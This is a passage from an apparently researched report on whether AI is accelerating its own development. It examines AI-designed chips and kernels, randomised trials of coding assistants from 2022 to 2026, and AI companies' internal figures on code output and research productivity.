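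The processor was a factory-ready layout that had not been manufactured. It measured 70 micrometres on a side, less than a tenth of the area of the quarter-millimetre square that Seitz showed on a single page in the 1990s. A second version of the agent designed a chip for running AI models in 80 hours, according to the title of a report cited in *CHIA* (2026), a paper on hardware research with agents. This is closer to a loop, because such a chip could run the AI that designs its successor.

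Agents still needed help with chip layout in 2026. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 chip layout tasks and found that they understood the concepts much better than they could carry out the work with real electronic design automation (EDA) tools. Stronger models have come out since that test in June.

In October, *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) described agents that extended a simple processor and tested each version on a reprogrammable chip, which can imitate a new circuit without anyone having to manufacture it. The agents wrote the code and did the detailed design. A person set the goals, suggested the main changes in architecture, approved the work and decided when to stop.

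None of these projects compared how long it takes to finish a commercial chip with and without agents. They show that AI can do more of the steps in chip design, but a company that saves a month on layout may still have to wait for verification or the factory.

### Why the gains may come in bursts

Fast gains like those in kernels can run out quickly, partly because code that already runs at a large fraction of its chip's peak speed has little room to improve. If Gemini's kernel had started at 50% of the peak, AlphaEvolve's 23% gain would have taken it to 62%, a second gain of the same size to 76% and a third to 93%, leaving too little room for a fourth.

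The other reason is parallel costs, those of processes that AI improves little or not at all. For two processes whose computing costs add up, Cunningham and colleagues write

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Here $A$ is overall efficiency, so $1/A$ is the total cost. $A_1$ is the efficiency of a process that AI does not improve and $A_2$ that of a process that it does. Suppose the second process starts with 60% of the cost, and AI makes it ten times as efficient every year while the first stays the same:

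| Year | Cost of process 1 | Cost of process 2 | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Growth in the year | Share of cost in process 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.000 | 1.00 | | 60% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.460 | 2.17 | 117% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.406 | 2.46 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.0006 | 0.401 | 2.50 | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Efficiency more than doubles in the first year, but growth has nearly stopped by the third, even though AI is still improving its own process as fast as ever. Overall efficiency can never exceed 2.5 unless somebody improves the first process. After one year, though, an observer could easily conclude that a loop had begun.

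The share in the last column is also an elasticity. At the start, a 1% gain in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.6%, but a year later by only 0.13%. This can end self-sustaining acceleration soon after it begins. For overall efficiency to speed up, the usual sum of elasticities must stay above one even after subtracting the share of cost that AI leaves alone. Suppose past discoveries contribute 0.7, and a 1% gain in overall efficiency makes AI capable enough to speed up discovery by 1.2%. At the start the result is

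$$0.7 + 0.6 \times 1.2 - 0.4 = 1.02$$

which is just enough. Once the second process has doubled in efficiency, its share of the cost is 43%, the result is about 0.6, and growth in overall efficiency slows.

Neither limit is permanent. A new chip has a higher peak and needs newly tuned kernels, which allows another burst of progress. Researchers can also replace a resource-intensive process entirely, and more capable AI may learn to improve the part it could not help with before. Progress could then come in spurts, and its long-run rate would depend on how often new ones start.

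### Years for a chip, days for a kernel

The two loops also run at very different speeds. Sequoia Capital says designing a chip typically takes years, and manufacturing and installing it take more time. The TPU v5e went to the factory with its AlphaChip layouts in August 2020, and Google announced it to cloud customers in August 2023, though its own engineers may have had it sooner. *Google Frozen chip* (Constantin, 2026) describes a report of a more recent project with a similar timeline, in which Google is developing a chip with Gemini built into its circuits for use by 2028. This could make the model up to ten times as efficient, but the chip could not use later improvements to the model.

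Improving a kernel takes hours or days. *FastKernels* (2026) tested how well coding agents could improve 132 operators, the individual steps of a model's computation. Three of the agents spent a median of 6 to 12 hours on each operator. Engineers can use a faster kernel as soon as it passes its tests, and the computing power it frees can go to experiments or the next search.

Even a strong chip loop could leave little trace in today's records. If one turn of the loop takes three years, only two fit between 2020 and 2026. The first turn produces a chip that AI helped to design. AI running on that chip can then help to design a better one in the second turn, which is the earliest that feedback could appear in the data. Companies work on several generations at once, which is how Google could tape out a TPU every 13 months, but starting more designs does not bring the feedback from any one of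 them sooner. A model trained on the TPUs of 2023 might help with a chip that reaches customers in 2026, and that chip's own contribution would arrive around 2029.

The effect of a kernel loop could show up within weeks, but mainly in a company's own records of training costs. Outsiders see a new model every few months and have to infer how efficiently it was trained. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of the yearly gain in overall training efficiency, and these range from 3.5-fold to tenfold, far too widely to reveal a 1% saving. Even a sudden 20% gain would equal only about eight weeks of progress at the lower rate.

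The kernel loop also runs out of room for improvement sooner because it runs so fast. Agents that need a day per attempt could bring a kernel close to its chip's peak performance within weeks. Further large gains would then require a new algorithm or a new chip, and a new chip takes years to develop.

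## Trials of AI coding assistants, 2022 to 2026

Tuning kernels is a small part of the programming behind an AI model. Engineers also write the code that prepares data, runs experiments and keeps thousands of chips working together, and AI assistants now help with all of it. Researchers can measure this help more rigorously than anything in the records of compilers and chips, because they can run randomised trials. They randomly choose which programmers may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results with and without it. With enough participants, random assignment evens out differences in skill and workload, so any remaining gap probably comes from the tool.

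### Trials of autocompletion

The first widely used assistants, such as GitHub Copilot, read what a programmer had typed and suggested the next few lines, much like autocompletion on a phone. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) report an experiment from May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a toy web server in JavaScript that had to pass 12 tests, and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, depending on speed.

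Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. The Copilot group took 55.8% less time, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 21% to 89%. This means they worked at about 2.3 times the speed, though later papers call the result "56% faster". Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

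Trials in real jobs gave smaller and much noisier results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials in which companies offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers. They measured how many pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is accepted.

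| Company | Developers | Trial period | Gain in completed pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | 27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | 18% | −19% to 55% |
| An electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | 54% | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 4,867 in the analysis | | 26% | 6% to 46% |

The intervals, calculated here from the published standard errors, are wide partly because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited had signed up after two weeks. Cui and colleagues compared everyone who received an offer with everyone who did not, because developers keen enough to use Copilot might also be more productive. They then scaled up the difference to estimate the gain among users. If 40% of the invited group used Copilot and the whole group completed 10% more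 pull requests, the gain among users would be 10/0.4, or 25%. This scaling would also multiply any chance difference between the groups by 2.5.

Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot. Accenture abandoned a separate trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. If the abandoned trial is included, with a guess at who had used Copilot, the combined gain falls to 21%.

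In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues randomly assigned 96 Google software engineers to work with or without three of the company's own AI features (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Each engineer had to add a message-logging service to existing code, a more realistic task than the toy server. The engineers took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and how often people used AI, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 21%. The interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the adjusted result is not statistically significant by the usual standard, although the difference in a simple comparison of the two groups was. The researchers also acknowledged the risk of bias in evaluating their own team's tools.

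### METR's trial of experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR pointed out two weaknesses in the earlier trials. Set tasks, such as writing a small web server, probably resembled code in the models' training data. In the company trials, developers could complete more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

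METR therefore used real tasks and fixed them in advance. It recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each developer listed bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.
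2. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review.
4. The developer reported the total time, including changes that reviewers asked for.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet with Cursor, a code editor that includes a chat and an agent that can edit files and run commands.

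The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. The 136 tasks with AI took 34% longer on average than the 110 without it. By the developers' own forecasts, though, the coin tosses had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. To correct for this, the researchers used a regression that adjusts for forecast difficulty. In simplified form it reads

$$\log(\text{time}) = a + b \cdot \text{AI} + c \cdot \log(\text{forecast}) + \text{error}$$

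where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The estimated effect, $e^b - 1$, was 19% more time with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Afterward, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but they thought it had taken 80. This mistake helps explain why they kept using an optional tool that slowed them down, since they would presumably have stopped if they had known.

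The screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Developers whose AI use METR could track accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they often had to clean up what they accepted. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and did the work by hand.

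### Objections to the result

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so unfamiliarity with the tools may explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues replied that developers with Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, and that developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. This is a reasonable answer for 2025, but as the researchers acknowledge, it leaves open whether people with hundreds of hours of practice would have done better.

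Another possibility is that the experiment changed how people worked. Some developers said they had used AI more than was useful because they were in a study about AI. The slowdown was not clearly different for those who reported using AI as they normally would, but the groups were too small to rule out a difference. Developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with it, which could mean extra features and tests or just longer code. However, developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than those who said their tasks had not, which is evidence against this explanation.

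The choice of participants matters most for interpreting the result. People who have spent five years on a project know things about it that are not written down, such as which odd line of code is there to support an old customer, and an AI model lacks that knowledge. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well, and several developers praised AI's help with unfamiliar ones. Becker and colleagues accept that AI could substantially speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. Their result applies to experts on mature projects, the group about which earlier trials provided the least evidence.

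METR's trial also had only sixteen developers. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates what other trials might find if AI's effects varied as much between settings as those of medical and economic interventions do. It gives a range from 55% less time to 193% more, and puts the probability of an average slowdown at between 66% and 79%. On this view, METR's trial is good evidence about its own setting but does not reliably predict results in others.

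### The repeat, and the tasks that never entered it

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the method.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The change from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less for the returning developers is harder to attribute to chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that, if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40.

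The size of the improvement is very uncertain because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

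Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. With AI, six of them take 2.1 hours each, and the other four take half an hour each because an agent does most of the work.

| Tasks the developer submits | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 hours | 14.6 hours | 27% less time |
| All but two of the agent's best tasks | 16 hours | 13.6 hours | 15% less time |
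| Only the six ordinary tasks | 12 hours | 12.6 hours | 5% more time |

AI actually saves this developer 27%, but it appears to be a hindrance if the agent's four best tasks are left out of the trial. The coin toss is still fair, though it applies to the wrong set of tasks. The trial also understates the benefit if the developers who gain most from AI don't take part. The problem grows as tools improve and developers get better at predicting where AI will help, so this kind of trial is least reliable when the effect is largest.

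Unfinished tasks can add to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. If people abandon tasks that take longer than expected, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Time also became hard to measure, because developers would start an agent on one task and work on another while it ran. Counting all the elapsed time overstates the time spent on the AI-assisted task, but counting only the time spent typing can leave out interruptions and the time needed to resume a task.

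METR (2026) concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the productivity gain, and that developers were likely getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, put the speedup at about 20% in an attempt to account for the missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose values that favour a high figure, so this result, too, illustrates how large an effect selection could hide.

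### Why the results do not form a trend

Put side by side, the trials seem to show assistants getting steadily worse until 2025 and then recovering:

| Trial | When | Participants and work | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2022 | 95 freelancers, one small program | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–23 | 4,867 company developers, normal work | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more |
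| Paradis and colleagues | 2024 | 96 Google engineers, one set task | 21% less time | 40% less to 3% more |
| Becker and colleagues | early 2025 | 16 open-source experts, 246 of their own tasks | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR's repeat, returning developers | from August 2025 | 10 open-source experts, their own tasks | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR's repeat, new developers | from August 2025 | 47 open-source developers, their own tasks | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

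The models improved throughout this period, so the early decline must have other causes. Each new trial used more experienced people or harder work than the one with the small web server, and Cui and colleagues measured output instead of time. The differences between trials therefore reflect the participants and their tasks more than the tools. To find out whether assistants are improving, researchers would have to give successive models to similar people doing the same work.

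The results also go out of date quickly. METR's first trial, which found a 19% slowdown, used data collected between February and June 2025. By February 2026, METR thought the slowdown had probably turned into a speedup.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only one step in a self-improvement loop. Participants worked on programming tasks that somebody had already chosen and described. AI research also involves deciding which experiments to run, waiting for computing power and interpreting the results, and none of these trials timed those steps. A shorter coding task shows that one worker was faster at one point in time, but not whether the gain is a one-time increase or the beginning of faster growth.

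### Felt speed and measured speed

AI companies ask their own staff how much AI helps them, which is simpler than running trials that may be slow or unreliable. The two trials that compared such beliefs with measurements suggest treating the answers with caution. Developers in METR's trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Freelancers in the 2022 experiment guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, when it had more than doubled the speed of those who finished. Both groups reported a moderate gain, though the measured effects were far apart. Such beliefs may reflect what people expect from a helpful tool more than what it did for them.

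People can misjudge how much AI changes their speed even if they are good at judging their work in other ways. In METR's first trial, the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6, so developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the difference AI made. A developer normally does a task only once, with or without AI, and so never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

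METR tried to ask better questions in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It found a threefold median gain in speed but at most a twofold gain in value. METR asked about value in several ways, including how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement.

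Speed and value differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise not have done. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The apparent gain in speed is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

so the researcher seems to work almost four times as fast. But without AI the website would not exist, and it may add little to the research. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. In this example, the researcher does the old tasks no faster than before, the new mix of tasks 3.9 times as fast, and produces work that is perhaps slightly more valuable.

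METR was sceptical of its own figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. Its own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the lowest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also gave noticeably different answers to two questions that should have had nearly the same answer.

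The respondents' estimate of their past gains is another reason for doubt. Their median estimate for March 2025 was a 1.3-fold gain in value, but that month fell in the middle of METR's first trial, in which developers were measurably slower with AI. The respondents did different work, so 1.3 could be right for them, but it is also close to the gain that the developers in the trial wrongly believed they had made. The respondents' median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5-fold.

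The survey probably overstates the gains from AI, and the repeat trial probably understates them. Surveys attract people with something to say about AI, while the trial lost some of the participants who gained most from using it. The trial's estimates are equivalent to speed gains of 4% and 22%, compared with 200% in the survey. The true gain in early 2026 could be almost anywhere between the trial's figures and the survey's.

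### Trials with agents

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first controlled study of how developers work with coding agents. Twenty regular Copilot users solved tasks with both Copilot and the agent OpenHands, in random order. The agent helped people complete some tasks they might not have managed otherwise, and with less effort. A trial with 20 participants can show that such gains are possible, but it is too small to measure their size reliably.

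The largest figures for agents come from a study without random assignment. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as the company introduced the agents Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. According to *What 24% More Merged PRs Tells Us About Rolling Out Codex CLI* (2026), a summary of the study, engineers who adopted the agents completed 24% more pull requests a day (interval 14.5% to 33.7%) than they would have without them, based on a statistical estimate called a synthetic control.

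This estimate is more precise than the one from the earlier company trials, but engineers were not randomly assigned to use an agent. They may start using one just when they have a lot of code to write, and would then have completed more pull requests anyway. The similarity between the 24% and the 26% that Cui and colleagues found for Copilot in 2022 and 2023 does not show that agents help no more than autocompletion did, because the starting points differ too much. In 2022 the comparison group had almost no AI help, whereas by 2026 engineers could already have been using other AI tools before they adopted an agent.

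Finished software may increase less than pull requests do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that agents made coding more productive, but that only part of the gain reached the firms' output because code reviews took longer and reviewers sent more work back.

Bennett and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger randomised experiment in India in August 2026, described in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. They registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services company to three groups: 849 without AI, 2,977 with a weaker model, and 2,980 who could also use stronger ones. They expected about 5,000 of them to attend. Each participant had a day to work on 14 programming tasks in two blocks, and hidden tests scored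 the results.

The design deals with the main problem in METR's repeat. Participants could not hold back tasks, because everyone received the same ones, and they could not stay away to avoid working without AI, because they learned their group only when they logged in. The researchers excluded any task that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt when given only the written assignment, because otherwise the experiment would mostly have tested the model and left people little to do. This also excludes the work on which AI saves the most time, so the results, when they appear, may understate what agents can do in an ordinary week. The group without AI contains only people in technical roles, because the researchers considered it unfair to ask sales and marketing staff to program unaided.

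In November 2026 METR tried a different approach, in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes an AI model, meaning it trains an existing model further for a particular purpose, so the task was a small piece of real AI development.

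Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This improvement came within a single year. None of the earlier trials compared successive models on the same work. The speedup is measured against an older model, not against working without AI, so it can't be compared with the results of the other trials.

The figure of 1.8 also depends on how quickly progress on the task slows down. Suppose participants with the older model had cut the program's running time by 48% after four hours and by 50% after eight. Participants with a slightly better model could then reach 50% after little more than four hours, and the model would appear to make them almost twice as fast. If progress had been steady, the same 1.8 would mean a much larger difference in what people could achieve by the end of the day. Repeating the test with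 each new model would show whether the gains are growing, but only if the task still leaves room for improvement.

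## Code output and research output inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The coding trials measured how quickly people finished tasks chosen in advance. AI companies can also observe the rest of the work, and in 2025 and 2026 they began to publish figures on how much of their own code and research AI was producing. These figures are far larger than the gains in the trials. They are evidence of faster AI progress only if the extra code is useful, if it lets each researcher do more research, and if more research leads to better models sooner. Some of the gain can disappear at each step.

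### From 8 times the code to 45 times

At Anthropic, the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that it had risen to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. By the second quarter it was eight times as high. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic then reported more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter and said Claude had written over 90% of code contributions in September, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026).

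Research output is very unlikely to have grown nearly as much as the jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter suggests. The two figures may also measure slightly different things, since the earlier one is for lines merged into production and the later one is for code contributed to the codebase.

The code that Claude did not write is also hard to explain. If both figures in the filing count lines, and Claude wrote 90% of them, the remaining 10% is 4.5 times an engineer's total output in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to have started writing more than four times as much code by hand just as Claude took over their coding. Claude's true share may be well above 90%, or other programs may have generated much of the remaining code. Anthropic says the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include such code.

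A few people could also account for much of the growth. Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to the "typical" engineer, but Kwa treats it as an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous year. That average would rise eightfold if nine out of ten engineers produced the same amount as before and the tenth produced 71 times as much.

AI-written code also tends to be longer. Kwa re-examined the ten developers in METR's first trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI. Their finished changes added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI.

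Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how a project's tasks depend on one another and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code, but engineers may write more code just because coding with an agent is more fun than other parts of the job. Some of the code also goes into products for customers, which does not directly help anyone build the next model.

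The share of code that AI writes is even less informative than the amount. If AI writes 90% of the code, total output has grown tenfold if engineers still write as much by hand as before, but has only doubled if they write a fifth as much. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers at a company with 90% AI-written code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code while its own index of model capability kept rising at a steady rate.

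### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on research as well as code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements, including the amount of AI research and development that AI performs. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, but did none of it fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

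IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then graded the tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

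One Claude model grades the work of another, which is an obvious weakness. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If a researcher used to finish a job in a day, and an agent now takes three days under light supervision, the job still counts as work that Claude leads.

The index may have grown more dramatically than automation itself, because it counts only work above a fixed level and can rise sharply even when automation increases steadily. The share that Claude led was about 1% in February or March, depending on the report. Suppose the categories form a bell curve from least to most automated, with only 1% above the threshold for AL4. Moving the whole curve up by 1.7 standard deviations would raise the share to 26%. That would be a large change in about half a year, but not a 26-fold increase in Claude's help. Another move of the same size would bring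 the share to 85%, after which it would have to level off.

OpenAI's figure measures an input, the share of its research compute used to run models that write code. That share grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. The figure includes computing power used on failed attempts as well as successful ones, and much of the growth could reflect a change in habits, such as letting agents run overnight or giving the same problem to ten agents and keeping the best answer.

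### If coding is half the job

Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose also that every finished piece of research needs both in fixed proportions. If AI makes coding $g$ times as fast, research output rises by a factor of

$$U = \frac{1}{0.5/g + 0.5}$$

If coding takes half of the working time, doing it eight times as fast raises output 1.8-fold, and doing it 45 times as fast raises output 1.96-fold. Even infinitely fast coding could only double output. Brooks described this limit for tools that remove only the accidental part of programming. Code review has already been a bottleneck at Anthropic, where people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it.

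Kwa noted that such a strict bottleneck is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own figure. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could use at most twice as much code as before. Engineers were producing eight times as much, so either most of the extra code was unnecessary or the bottleneck was not strict. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that the new code is as concise and useful as the old. Under these assumptions, the simplest version of his model sets research output equal to the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times the code therefore gives √8, or about 2.83, times the research output.

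A more general version allows for different elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily code can replace other work. The last column applies Kwa's equations to the 45-fold figure:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of coding implied by 8× code | Share of time then spent coding | Research output with 8× code | Research output with 45× code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× | 3.7× |
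| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× | 6.7× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× | 12.2× |

If code output has grown eightfold, the estimated effect on research hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend little time on it, so they could have produced eight times as much only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speed-up would explain the same increase. These two effects nearly cancel when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4. When it has grown by a factor of 45, they no longer do, and the estimates range from 3.7 to 12.2 depending on the elasticity, so the larger increase is much less informative about research.

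The estimate of 2.83 falls if the new code differs from the old. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and Kwa's calculation for this case gives 2.3 to 2.7. If AI-written code is also longer for the same function, the range falls further, to between 1.8 and 2.1 at Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 times the length. He doubts that longer code explains much more of the rise in output, because AI was already writing most of the code when output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level. His overall estimate is about 2.5.

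Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and moderate discounts for longer or low-value code are enough to change the conclusion. If the code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, the useful amount has grown 2.7-fold and research output only 1.6-fold. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly. Kwa uses this assumption to infer from the extra code that code can replace other work. Someone who is sure that it can't would conclude from the same figure that researchers are writing too much code.

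### The other half

AI may also speed up the half of the job that isn't coding. If that work went 1.3 times as fast, the maximum overall speedup under a strict bottleneck would rise from 2 to 2.6 times, and Kwa's simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2 times.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task of making a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gains depend heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so Anthropic warns against reading them as real training speedups. They do show that Claude became much better at carrying out a well-defined experiment.

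Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

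In another test, agents had to find out how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor supervision and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

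### A fourfold gain, according to the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about their output across their whole job, which avoids having to guess how much of the job is coding. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects should exclude some of the new, low-value work that inflates other estimates. Anthropic found the answer plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

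An earlier survey shows how much survey design can matter. In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to decide whether the model was close to automating research. The key question was whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The employees also estimated their own productivity gains, which ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, according to the model's system card.

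METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, criticises how Anthropic used the answers to its employee survey. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. Anthropic told employees in the survey's introduction that their answers would help decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached a higher risk level, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have encouraged cautious answers.

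Five of the 16 initially gave a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but based that judgement largely on other evidence, such as its own tests.

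METR's review does not cover the later poll of 130 people, but its criticisms of self-reports apply to both surveys. The two may be biased in opposite directions, because the February survey gave employees reasons to understate the model's abilities, while the later poll is prone to the usual overestimates.

A fourfold productivity gain can also mean several things. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt separates them by asking what the company would accept in exchange for giving up AI. It could have every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, or it could have four times as many employees. The extra speed is worth much more, because a larger staff has to coordinate and some of its work has to wait for other work. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview was worth a fourfold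 increase in speed. He guessed it was worth a speedup of about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a true fourfold increase in speed would not make AI research four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt's rough model is

$$\text{research progress} = \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{experiment compute}^{0.45}$$

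If both inputs quadruple, progress quadruples. If labour quadruples while compute stays the same, progress rises by $4^{0.55}$, or about 2.1-fold. Greenblatt also assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect in this model. The total gain is then

$$\frac{2}{3} \times 2.14 + \frac{1}{3} \approx 1.76$$

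The same calculation works for the other estimates of how much faster researchers have become:

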